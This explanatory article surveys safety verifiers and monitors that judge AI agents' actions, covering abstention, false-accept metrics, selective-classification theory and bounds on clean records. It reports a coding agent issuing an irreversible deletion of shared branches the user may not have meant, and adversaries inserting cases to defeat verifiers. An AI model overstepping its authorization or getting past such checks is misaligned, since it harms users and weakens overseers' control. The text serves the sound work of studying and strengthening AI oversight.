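# Safety verifiers that avoid false accepts by abstaining, and what the abstentions cost

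## What can a safety verifier say besides "safe" and "unsafe"?

A safety verifier is a program or model that judges whether an AI system's output or proposed action is safe or correct. It might check a mathematical proof, a piece of code, an answer to a question or a command that would delete files. Some verifiers use formal logic, and others are language models. A verifier that watches a running system is usually called a monitor. A false accept occurs when a verifier passes something unsafe or incorrect, which is the error verifiers are meant to prevent.

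Besides accepting or rejecting a case, a verifier can abstain by answering "cannot decide", which leaves the case for someone or something else to deal with. Abstaining in the right places makes a verifier more reliable. It also makes a record of no false accepts easy to achieve, because a verifier that abstains on nearly everything has few chances to accept something unsafe. The value of such a record depends a good deal on what happens to the undecided cases.

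### An agent whose actions go through a check

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software for a user by issuing commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident the company logged with its own agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

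In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, receives a command like this and the user's messages before the command runs, and either allows or blocks it. It would block this deletion because the request was vague and the action destructive and irreversible. Routine steps, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the classifier.

Checks of this kind are now common. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI has a similar check for its Codex agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent may act freely, and 720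 went to a separate reviewer model, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

Two verdicts are enough for a command that is plainly harmless or plainly destructive. They fit the branch deletion badly because it is fine if the user meant the shared branches and damaging if not, and the request doesn't make clear which. Uncertainty about what the user authorized causes many of the errors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

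Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, argue that a safe/unsafe label merges two questions, whether an action is harmful in itself and whether it suits this user in this context. Their guard model returns EXECUTE, ASK or REFUSE for each proposed action. It computes a probability for each verdict, and if REFUSE is at least as probable as either of the others, the action stops there. Otherwise the guard compares the remaining two,

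$$q_E = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A},$$

where $p_E$ and $p_A$ are the probabilities of EXECUTE and ASK, and lets the action run only if $q_E$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ sends more actions to the user and lowering it lets more run unattended, while the refusals stay as they were.

The option of withholding a decision comes from character recognition. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rate of rejected characters. Chow later gave an optimum rule for when to reject, and a general relation between the error and reject rates, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

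### Three verdicts against two truths

If we assume that every proposed action is either safe or unsafe, whatever the verifier's verdict, then the three verdicts give six possible outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for two invented verifiers, A and B, which check the same 1,000 actions, 950 of them safe and 50 unsafe.

| Verdict | Safe actions (950) | Unsafe actions (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Correct accept: A 890, B 95 | False accept: A 10, B 0 |
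| Reject | False reject: A 60, B 0 | Correct reject: A 40, B 5 |
| Abstain | Undecided: A 0, B 855 | Undecided: A 0, B 45 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts. They differ mainly in what they divide by.

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | Share of all presented cases on which the verifier abstains | 0% | 90% |
| Coverage | Share of all presented cases that the verifier decides (one minus the abstention rate) | 100% | 10% |
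| Acceptance rate | Share of all presented cases that the verifier accepts | 90% | 9.5% |
| Selective risk | Error rate among the cases that the verifier decides | 7% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of accepted cases that are in fact safe or correct | 98.9% | 100% |
| False-accept rate | Share of unsafe or incorrect cases that the verifier accepts | 20% | 0% |
| Recall of safe cases | Share of safe or correct cases that the verifier accepts | 93.7% | 10% |

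B has perfect selective risk, precision and false-accept rate, but it accepts only 95 of the 950 safe actions and leaves 900 actions for somebody else to decide. Of those 900, 45 are unsafe, or 5%, the same proportion as in the original thousand. A person who takes over from B therefore faces the same odds on each action as with no verifier, and has a tenth fewer actions to review.

A's ten false accepts are 1.1% of everything it accepted and 20% of everything unsafe, and a report could quote either figure. The first is the complement of precision, which looks good whenever unsafe cases are rare. Even a verifier that accepted all 1,000 actions without checking them would have a precision of 95%. Selective risk has a different weakness, since it counts both kinds of error together. Of A's 70 errors, 60 are safe actions that it blocked, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

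Acceptance rate and coverage are easy to confuse because they are equal for a verifier that never rejects anything. B rejects five actions, so its acceptance rate (9.5%) is lower than its coverage (10%). Both rates also depend on which cases count as presented to the verifier. Trębacz and colleagues report an approval rate of 99.1% for the actions that reached OpenAI's reviewer and an effective rate of 99.93% for all actions, including those that never left the sandbox.

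Their snapshot also can't fill in a table like the one above, because it gives the total for each verdict (713 approved, 7 denied) without splitting it into safe and unsafe actions. To calculate the precision and the false-accept rate, someone has to determine, independently of the verifier, whether each action was safe. Trębacz and colleagues did this with synthetic test cases, where the reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions, a false-accept rate of 9.7%.

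Most verifiers can trade coverage against risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the trade in terms of a selection function $g(x)$, which is 1 when the system decides case $x$ and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average of $g$, and the selective risk is

$$R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{E[g(x)]},$$

where $E$ denotes the average over cases and the loss $\ell$ is 1 if the decision $f(x)$ differs from the truth $y$ and 0 if it matches. Setting a confidence threshold fixes $g$, and each threshold gives one pair of values. Plotting selective risk at every coverage the verifier can reach gives the risk–coverage curve, which various summary measures compress into a single number. A sits on such a plot at 100% coverage and 7% risk, and B at 10% coverage and zero risk. They could well be the same model with the threshold in two places.

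Geifman and El-Yaniv measured real curves for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, their network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it had to decide every one. With a threshold chosen to keep the error under 5%, it decided 96% of the test images and got 4.9% of those wrong. With a target of 1%, it decided 79% and got 0.9% of those wrong. It therefore avoided most of its errors by abstaining on about a fifth of the images, a much better trade-off than B's.

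Chen and colleagues treat abstaining as the right answer for some actions, which the two-column table does not allow. In their test set of 1,436 actions, 34% have ASK as the true label because the action is admissible but its intent or target is under-determined. The label can also depend on the user. A cautious user wants to confirm anything irreversible, while a permissive one has approved routine work in advance.

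This calls for two further measures. The over-ask rate is the share of actions fit to run on which the guard asks for confirmation, and the under-ask rate is the share of actions needing confirmation that the guard runs without asking. DeepSeek-V3, one of the general-purpose models tested as a guard, had the lowest over-ask rate of all, 3.7%, but an under-ask rate above 57%. An under-ask is not always a false accept, since the user might have said yes. An action that needs confirmation can be placed in the two-column table only after the user has answered.

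Sources use different names for the same error. Anthropic calls a dangerous action that the classifier lets through a "false negative", because "positive" there means dangerous. Where "positive" means "safe" or "correct", the same error is a false positive. Anthropic's false-negative rate of 17%, on 52 real cases of an overeager agent, is therefore a false-accept rate.

The word "reject" causes worse confusion. In research that follows Chow, "reject" means to abstain and "accept" means to decide. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) uses both words this way, so an action that a classifier confidently labelled unsafe would count as accepted. Here, to reject an action always means to judge it unsafe.

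### Why a verifier abstains

Sometimes the evidence is ambiguous. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes regions where two classes, such as safe and unsafe, overlap because the information available to the model doesn't determine the answer. More training data of the same sort won't help there. In the branch deletion, the missing information is what the user meant, and one question to the user would supply it. The paper also counts as ambiguous the cases a model gets wrong because it is too simple for the pattern it has to learn. A more expressive model might do better on those.

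Systems don't reliably abstain when they lack evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 300 claims, which they had to check against a fixed packet of passages. The test was then repeated with the relevant passages removed, leaving only unrelated ones. The models still returned a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. They may have gotten some of those right from memory, but nothing in the packet supported the verdicts.

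A verifier may also abstain because a case is unlike anything in its training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls this novelty rejection and defines it as abstaining where there was little or no training data. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes of such cases, including broken sensors, gradual changes in the world and inputs that an attacker designed to mislead. For an agent's verifier, a command for a tool released after its training would qualify. The safe and unsafe classes may not overlap at all here, and the model's own confidence may be unreliable so far from its training data. A novelty check can instead compare the new case with the training set before the verifier gives a verdict. Asking the user may not help much unless the user knows the tool.

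Then there are cases where the check simply didn't finish. A time-out or a garbled reply carries no information about whether the action is safe, and systems treat it in different ways:

- Codex reports time-outs separately from denials, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, and informs the agent that a time-out alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.
- Claude Code denies an action if its server-side check returns no verdict, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation.
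- *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a rule table that denies a tool call when its declared and actual operations differ, but sends it to review when the policy or risk data needed for the decision are unavailable. An agent's own declaration of unresolved ambiguity also leads to review.

The same broken connection could thus be logged as a denial in one system and as a review in another. Under the measures above, it is an abstention in both, whatever the system does next. Counting it as a rejection would make a verifier with a bad network look strict. Pavlíček and colleagues also count failed runs separately from completed runs that ended without a verdict, which seems the better practice, since failed runs need an engineering fix.

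### What abstention is not

Abstention is a verdict, and deferral is what may follow it: passing the case to another decision maker, usually a human reviewer. Engineers often call this escalation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as an interruption that suspends the agent until a higher authority responds, and allows that authority to be a person, a more privileged agent or an external workflow. In *AgentTrust* (2026), which has four verdicts, REVIEW likewise goes to a human or to a second policy. (Its WARN still lets the action run, so for counting purposes it is an acceptance.)

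A verifier can also abstain when there is nobody to defer to. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a mode for unattended runs that automatically denies nearly every action that would otherwise have prompted the user, so the session never waits for an answer.

A verifier's abstention also differs from an AI model's refusal to answer a user. When a chatbot declines to give instructions for making a poison, it decides what happens to the request, and a verifier could judge that refusal like any other output. A verifier that abstains leaves its case undecided. The REFUSE verdict in *SAFETY SENTRY* is therefore a rejection, not an abstention. On the three occasions when Codex stopped to ask the user, the agent was responding to rejections by the reviewer, which had not abstained.

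A refusal can cause an abstention when the verifier is a language model. Claude Code's classifier has to read descriptions of dangerous actions to judge them, and sometimes a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request, so the classifier gives no verdict. Claude Code then blocks the action, but the block doesn't count toward the 3 in a row or 20 in total that would pause auto mode and start prompting the user again.

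## Why does ruling out every false accept force a verifier to abstain?

A verifier gives the same verdict to any two cases it can't tell apart. If one is safe and the other is unsafe, accepting both lets the unsafe one through and rejecting both blocks the safe one, so only abstaining avoids an error on either. The branch deletion in Claude Code was such a case.

Strictly speaking, a ban on false accepts rules out acceptance and nothing else. A verifier could comply by rejecting every case it was unsure of, at the price of blocking a lot of safe work. It has to abstain if it must avoid false rejects as well. (If it may make a few errors, it can weigh them against the price of abstaining, as Chow's rule does.)

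### A threshold above every unsafe test case

Exact look-alikes are an extreme case. More often, a verifier computes a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe cases overlap. Suppose that higher scores mean safer, and that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for unsafe cases and 3 for safe cases. If both errors were equally bad and both kinds of case equally common, a verifier that had to decide every case would do best with a threshold of 1.5, and would get 6.7% of each kind wrong.

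The verifier's developers want no false accepts. They score *m* unsafe test cases and set the acceptance threshold at the highest score, so the verifier accepts none of those cases. The table gives the average threshold, the share of safe cases that score above it, and the expected false-accept rate on new cases.

| Unsafe test cases (*m*) | Average threshold | Safe cases accepted | Expected false-accept rate |
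|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 69% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 20% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 8% | 0.001% |

The last column follows from a short argument. Take a new unsafe case from the same source as the test cases. Together they make *m* + 1 draws from one distribution, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The verifier accepts the new case only if it is the highest of them all, so

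$$E[\text{false-accept rate}] = \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

The formula holds for any continuous distribution of scores, not just a bell curve, because continuity excludes ties. It therefore holds however well the score separates safe cases from unsafe ones. The quality of the score affects only how many safe cases the verifier accepts. If the safe cases had a mean of 5 instead of 3, the verifier tested on 10,000 unsafe cases would accept 87% of them rather than 20%, with the same expected false-accept rate. The formula gives an average over possible test sets, so estimating how bad one particular verifier might be requires a confidence bound.

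Each tenfold increase in testing cuts the expected false-accept rate to a tenth and, in this example, roughly halves the share of safe cases accepted. The false-accept rate never reaches zero unless the verifier accepts nothing, because a normal distribution has no highest possible score.

The verifier must still either reject each case below the threshold or abstain on it. If the developers also want to rule out false rejects, they will let it reject only cases that score below every safe test case. With 1,000 test cases of each kind, this second threshold averages −0.24. The verifier then decides about 40% of the cases and abstains on nearly 60%, although it could have decided all of them with an error rate of 6.7%.

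### Deciding only where every hypothesis agrees

More testing made that verifier abstain more often because the scores overlapped. When scores don't overlap, more examples can let a verifier abstain less often without making errors. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) shows when this is possible.

El-Yaniv and Wiener start from a set of hypotheses, each a rule that gives every possible case one of two labels, here safe or unsafe. They make the noise-free assumption that one hypothesis in the set is true and every label in the training data agrees with it. The learner discards every hypothesis that gets a training example wrong, and decides a new case only if all the remaining hypotheses give it the same label. The true hypothesis is always among them, so a label they all agree on cannot be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this perfect learning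 because the error rate is zero with certainty, not just with high probability.

They also prove that no other strategy with the same guarantee decides more cases. Suppose another method gives a verdict on a case where two surviving hypotheses disagree. Both hypotheses fit the examples so far, and the verdict is wrong if the one it contradicts is true. Any method with this guarantee must therefore abstain on such cases.

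If the number of hypotheses is finite, the price falls as examples accumulate. With *m* examples, $|F|$ hypotheses and $|X|$ possible cases, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left((\ln 2)\min(|F|,|X|) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With 1,000 hypotheses, at least as many possible cases, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the guaranteed coverage is only 30%. With 10,000 examples, it rises to 93%. By an older bound quoted in the same paper, a learner that never abstains and follows any one surviving hypothesis has an error rate of at most 1% after the same 1,000 examples. Removing that last 1% of error can therefore require abstaining on up to 70% of cases.

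These are worst-case guarantees, but for some sets of hypotheses, what happens is close to the worst case. El-Yaniv and Wiener give the example of a set in which each hypothesis picks out one case from a long list. If exactly one action on the list is dangerous, each safe example shows only that that particular action is safe. The learner has to rule out actions one at a time, and it will seldom encounter the rare ones.

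They also describe a compromise in which the learner decides a random fraction of the disputed cases by following one of the surviving hypotheses. With the numbers above, the learner could double its coverage to 60% with an error rate of at most about 0.75%.

With infinitely many hypotheses, it may be impossible to guarantee any coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this for straight-line boundaries in a plane. In their construction, the cases lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, and the true boundary is a line between the arcs. A new case between two known neighbours on an arc lies slightly beyond the straight segment joining them. A line consistent with all the known cases can always pass between that segment and the new case, so the learner abstains on every new case, however many examples it has seen.

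Whether this happens in practice depends on where the cases lie. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that coverage with straight-line boundaries approaches 100% as examples accumulate, if the cases come from a mixture of a fixed number of normal distributions. The rule also takes little computation. The verifier adds the new case to the examples, first labelled safe and then labelled unsafe, and abstains if a straight line can separate the safe cases from the unsafe ones both times.

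The guarantee of zero false accepts depends on noise-free labels. One mislabelled example can eliminate the true hypothesis, after which the remaining hypotheses may agree on a wrong answer. The same can happen if the true rule was never in the set, perhaps because nobody thought of that kind of hazard. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, dropped the noise-free assumption and got a weaker guarantee. By abstaining in a region that shrinks as data accumulate, a classifier can match the best hypothesis in the set on the cases it decides. That hypothesis may make errors, so a classifier that is "perfect" in this sense can still produce false accepts.

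### Broad rules and narrow hazards

How fast the abstentions disappear depends on what hazards the hypotheses allow. Suppose that cases lie along a line, that everything above some unknown point is safe, and that everything below it is unsafe. After *m* examples the verifier knows the highest unsafe case and the lowest safe one, and it abstains only between them. A new case lands in that gap only if it is closer to the true threshold than every example on its side. Among *m* + 1 cases at most two can be the closest on their side, so the probability of an abstention is at most

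$$\frac{2}{m+1},$$

or about 2% after 100 examples and 0.2% after 1,000. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, add this up over a sequence of *T* cases and get at most $2\log T$ abstentions on average, with no errors. In 10,000 cases that is fewer than 20.

Now suppose instead that everything on the line is safe except for at most one hazard, which can be any interval, however narrow. Even after a verifier has seen a million cases, all of them safe, a hazard could still fit between any two neighbours. Any new case could therefore be unsafe, so the verifier can accept only exact repeats of the cases it has seen.

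If there is only one hazard, finding it helps a great deal, because any case with a known safe case between it and the hazard must also be safe. But the verifier must again abstain everywhere if there may be another hazard it hasn't found. *Activized Learning* (2011) makes this point about unions of intervals, where a spare interval lets a hypothesis classify a tiny region differently at any location.

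*Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) quantifies the contrast for hypotheses that differ from the truth on at most a small share *r* of the cases. Together, thresholds this accurate leave at most 2*r* of the cases in dispute, whereas intervals this accurate leave every case in dispute if the true interval is narrower than *r*.

The star number measures the difference between these sets of hypotheses. Given a starting hypothesis, such as "everything is safe", a group of cases qualifies if, for each case, another hypothesis in the set changes that case's label and no other label in the group. The star number is the size of the largest qualifying group. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) calculates that it is 2 for thresholds. It is infinite for intervals and for straight-line boundaries in two or more dimensions.

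*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) shows that the share of cases in dispute after *m* examples is at most on the order of the star number divided by *m*. If the star number is infinite, no guarantee holds for every distribution of cases, and a verifier that allows no errors may have to keep abstaining at the same rate no matter how many examples it gets.

One way to reduce abstentions is to use outside knowledge about the hazards to rule out the hypotheses that force the verifier to abstain. If no hazard is narrower than some width *w*, the verifier can accept anything between two safe examples less than *w* apart, since no hazard would fit between them. On a line of length 1 with *w* = 0.01, a little over a hundred evenly spaced safe examples would be enough to cover the line.

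The other way is to tolerate a few errors. Goel and colleagues consider a line with up to *d* hazards and a learner that compares each new case with its nearest known neighbours on either side. The learner gives the new case their label if they agree and abstains if they differ. It makes at most *d* errors, because each error reveals a previously unknown hazard or gap between hazards. Its abstentions grow only with the logarithm of the number of cases. With one hazard and 10,000 cases, it would make at most one error and a few dozen abstentions.

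This looks much better than abstaining on everything, but the one error may be the false accept that the verifier was there to prevent. The learner also needs to find out the true label after each case, which would be too late for some hazards.

### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

The demand for zero errors is older than the work on coverage. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) called a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces answers "Yes" only on positive cases and "No" only on negative ones. The program may also answer "I don't know". They noted that reliability is very easy to achieve, because an algorithm can look at no examples and produce a program that always answers "I don't know".

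They therefore also required the program to be useful, meaning that with high probability it answers "I don't know" on at most a small share ε of the cases. Unlike reliability, which has to hold for every case, usefulness is an average over the cases that turn up.

Their method relies on a teacher who breaks a complicated concept into simple parts and teaches one part at a time. One of their examples is a simplified tax rule for who counts as a dependent, with parts such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college". For each part, the learner keeps a list of every formula that fits the examples so far, and it relies on the part only when all the formulas on that part's list agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener later studied the same unanimity rule. The lists stay short enough for the method to be practical because the teacher makes each part a simple combination of earlier ones.

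Rivest and Sloan assume that the cases come from a fixed distribution, while *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) lets an adversary choose them. A learner in this framework must, with high probability, never give an inaccurate answer, and it may abstain only a limited number of times. It learns the true answer whenever it abstains. If there are finitely many hypotheses and one is true, each abstention eliminates at least one, so the limit is the number of hypotheses minus one.

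They illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. A learner that reasons about the pairs abstains at most 89 times before it can predict whether there will be a fight on any evening. One that only memorizes outcomes might have to see all 1,024 possible combinations of patrons.

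Another of their examples shows how many abstentions a ban on errors can require. The rule to be learned is a conjunction, a list of conditions on *n* yes/no features that must all hold. A learner that is allowed to guess can answer "false" whenever it is unsure, and it will make at most *n* + 1 mistakes. If guessing is banned, the number of abstentions can grow in proportion to $2^{n/2}$. With 40 features, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second can need on the order of a million abstentions.

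Suppose that "true" means "safe", so that an action is safe only if every condition on the list holds. The guessing learner then makes no false accepts and at most 41 false rejects, in which it calls a safe action "unsafe". In this problem, a learner can therefore avoid false accepts without abstaining, provided that somebody corrects each false reject. It needs an enormous number of abstentions only if false rejects are banned too.

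### When the new cases come from somewhere else

The 1/(*m* + 1) formula assumes that new unsafe cases resemble those in the test set, and the 2/(*m* + 1) bound assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. An attacker or a new tool breaks these assumptions. A verifier that accepts no unsafe cases from the old source may still accept some from a new one.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first substantial guarantees for arbitrary test cases. Its classifier has a low error rate on the test cases and rarely abstains on cases like those it trained on, but it needs the option to abstain and access in advance to the whole set of test cases, without their labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that this access is essential, because without it the task is impossible even for intervals. A verifier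 that checks each of an agent's actions as it comes doesn't have this access.

Goel and colleagues study a learner that receives cases one at a time. Ordinary cases come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of others, though it can't falsify their labels. Every error counts against the learner, while an abstention counts only if the case was ordinary. The learner never finds out which cases the adversary inserted.

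Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, worked out how errors trade against abstentions in this setting. Their results depend on the VC dimension *d*, which is the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. (It is 1 for thresholds.) If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases, then for any β > 0 it can keep to

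$$\text{errors} \le \frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}, \qquad E[\text{abstentions on ordinary cases}] \le \frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

For a million cases with *d* = 1 and β = 1,000,000, that means at most 48 errors and an average of at most two abstentions on ordinary cases.

The problem is much harder if the learner doesn't know what ordinary cases look like. Against an adversary that fixes its insertions in advance, Blanchard and colleagues' method makes on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ errors and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ abstentions on ordinary cases, where *T* is the number of cases and the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. Leaving aside constant factors, a million cases with *d* = 1 might mean 1,000 errors and 1,000 abstentions, or 10 errors and 100,000 abstentions. At α = 0, the number of errors doesn't grow with *T*, but the learner may have to abstain on a constant share of all cases.

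No learner can do better than this by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems. The proof builds many blocks of risky cases that all look alike and picks one at random to be the ordinary block. A learner can't save its abstentions for the other, inserted blocks because it can't tell which they are.

This model's scoring makes the learner look better than it should because it doesn't penalize abstentions on inserted cases. In a deployed system, someone or something still has to handle them, and an attacker who can't get an unsafe action accepted could still cause a great many abstentions.

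### Programs that no checker can decide

So far the verifier has abstained because it lacked information, but a program checker can have the complete text of a program and still be unable to decide whether it is safe. Logicians call a checker sound if it makes no false accepts, and complete if it accepts every safe program. A checker that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, like Rivest and Sloan's program that always answers "I don't know".

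No checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete for a property such as "never deletes the user's files". This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose we add a line that deletes the files to the end of a program that otherwise leaves them alone. The new program is unsafe exactly when the original stops, so a sound and complete checker could determine whether the original stops. Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do.

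A sound checker has to miss infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding them as a list of exceptions would make it both sound and complete, which is impossible. For each safe program it misses, the checker must either wrongly reject it or answer "unknown". A compiler with a strict type checker, for example, rejects any program it can't show to be well typed, including some that would run without trouble.

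Accepting a program is harder to justify than rejecting it. If the program deletes the files on a given input, running it on that input for long enough will reveal the deletion, but no amount of running will show that it never deletes them.

Practical checkers usually reason about a simplified version of the program, and some of their "unknown" answers come from the simplification. Suppose a checker tracks only the range of each number, and *x* lies between 0 and 10. It computes that *x* − *x* lies between −10 and 10, so *x* − *x* + 1 lies between −9 and 11. That range includes zero, so the checker can't rule out a crash when the program divides by *x* − *x* + 1, even though the value is always 1. A more precise checker would get this case right but still fail on others. These questions are decidable in principle because real computers have finite memory, but an exhaustive search would take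 far too long, so checkers also answer "unknown" when they reach a time limit.

Goel and colleagues draw a parallel with learned classifiers, where soundness corresponds to making few errors on the cases the classifier decides, and completeness to abstaining on few ordinary cases. The parallel is limited because a sound program checker has a proof for everything it accepts, while a learned verifier has at best a guarantee that depends on where its cases come from.

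### Why real verifiers abstain more than the ideal

Some abstentions are unavoidable, then, but most learned verifiers abstain more often than their error rates alone would require. The usual yardstick is an imaginary oracle that ranks a classifier's verdicts perfectly, with every correct one ahead of every wrong one. If the classifier gets a share *a* of all cases right when it decides everything, then at coverage *c* the oracle's accuracy is

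$$\min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right).$$

It makes no errors until it has used up all the correct verdicts, and beyond that point it has to include wrong ones.

Verifier A from the earlier table had a selective risk of 7% at full coverage, so *a* is 0.93. With perfect ranking, it could have decided 93% of the actions without an error. Verifier B made no errors but decided only 10% of the actions. If A and B are the same model at two thresholds, poor ranking could account for the 83-percentage-point difference in coverage.

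Real classifiers fall in between. At 96% coverage, Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifier got 4.9% of the images wrong, while the oracle would have gotten 2.6% wrong. At 79% coverage, the classifier still made a few errors, while the oracle would have made none.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the difference between the oracle's accuracy and the real one the selective classification gap, and show that the sum of five terms limits its size:

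$$\text{gap}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

The Bayes term is the overlap described at the start of this section, which the oracle formula ignores. In the example with normal scores, deciding every case gives *a* = 0.933, so the formula predicts 93% coverage without errors. The actual verifier, with 1,000 test cases of each kind, decided about 40%. Rabanser and Papernot found that more noise lowered accuracy at a given coverage, both on two artificial clusters of points that they gradually spread into each other and on photographs that human labellers disagreed about.

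The approximation term covers models that are too simple for the task. On two image datasets, larger networks came closer to the oracle than a small one did.

Ranking error occurs when a classifier is more confident in some wrong verdicts than in some right ones. It is especially harmful for a verifier that may not make any false accepts, because a single unsafe case with a very high score forces the threshold above that score. The verifier then has to abstain on every safe case that scored lower.

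A common remedy is calibration, which adjusts the confidence scores so that, for example, verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot show that this often doesn't improve abstention, because if the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, the classifier decides the same cases at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, can change the order slightly. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, it made the scores more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged.

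Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it reordered the cases. One suggested test for ranking error is to train a second model to predict where the first one goes wrong. If the second model predicts those errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved.

The statistical term comes from setting the threshold and measuring accuracy on a finite number of cases. It is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

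The last term combines imperfect training with changes in the cases. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs, and on tissue images from a different hospital than those in the training data. The gap widened as the images differed more from the training data, and the classifiers became confidently wrong. A verifier with this problem makes more errors on the cases it decides, and abstaining when its confidence is low no longer removes those errors, because it makes them with high confidence.

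This analysis treats false accepts and false rejects as equally bad, a limitation that Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge. A verifier could therefore have a small gap even if most of its remaining errors were false accepts.

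## How much does a record of zero false accepts prove?

Suppose a verifier accepts *n* cases in a test, and somebody checks them all and finds every one safe. The verifier may still accept unsafe cases now and then. If a share *p* of the cases it accepts were unsafe, and the cases were independent of one another, it would have a clean record with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

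$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Any higher rate would have produced at least one false accept more than 95% of the time. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The formula bounds the share of accepts that are unsafe (one minus precision) if *n* is the number of accepted cases, and the false-accept rate if *n* is the number of unsafe cases in the test. Verifier B from the first section accepted 95 actions and was tested on 50 unsafe ones, so its two perfect scores are compatible with up to 3.1% of its accepts being unsafe and a false-accept rate of up to 5.8%. Using all 1,000 presented actions as *n* would give a bound of 0.3%, but most of those actions were never accepted,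 and a verifier that abstained on everything would get the same bound.

### Fewer accepts, weaker evidence

The table shows what zero false accepts in 10,000 presented cases proves at different acceptance rates, and how many presented cases the verifier would need to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

| Acceptance rate | Accepts to check | Upper bound on unsafe share of accepts | Presented cases needed for a bound of 0.1% |
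|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,995 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.06% | 5,990 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.6% | 59,900 |
| 1% | 100 | 3.0% | 299,500 |

Bounding the share of accepts that are false at 0.1% requires 2,995 checked accepts with no errors, whatever the acceptance rate. A verifier that accepts 5% of cases must process about 60,000 cases to produce that many. If one checked accept is false, the requirement rises to 4,742 accepts.

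Someone also has to check, independently of the verifier, whether each accept was safe. If these checks miss half of the unsafe accepts, the upper bound on the false-accept rate doubles.

### When hazards are rare

If 1 case in 1,000 is unsafe, a verifier that accepts 500 of 10,000 cases at random has a 61% chance ($0.999^{500}$) of making no false accepts. The bound of 0.6% can't rule out such a verifier, because it is six times the overall rate of unsafe cases. B's record of 95 clean accepts is much shorter but more informative. One in twenty of B's actions was unsafe, so 95 actions chosen at random would have had less than a 1% chance of including no unsafe ones.

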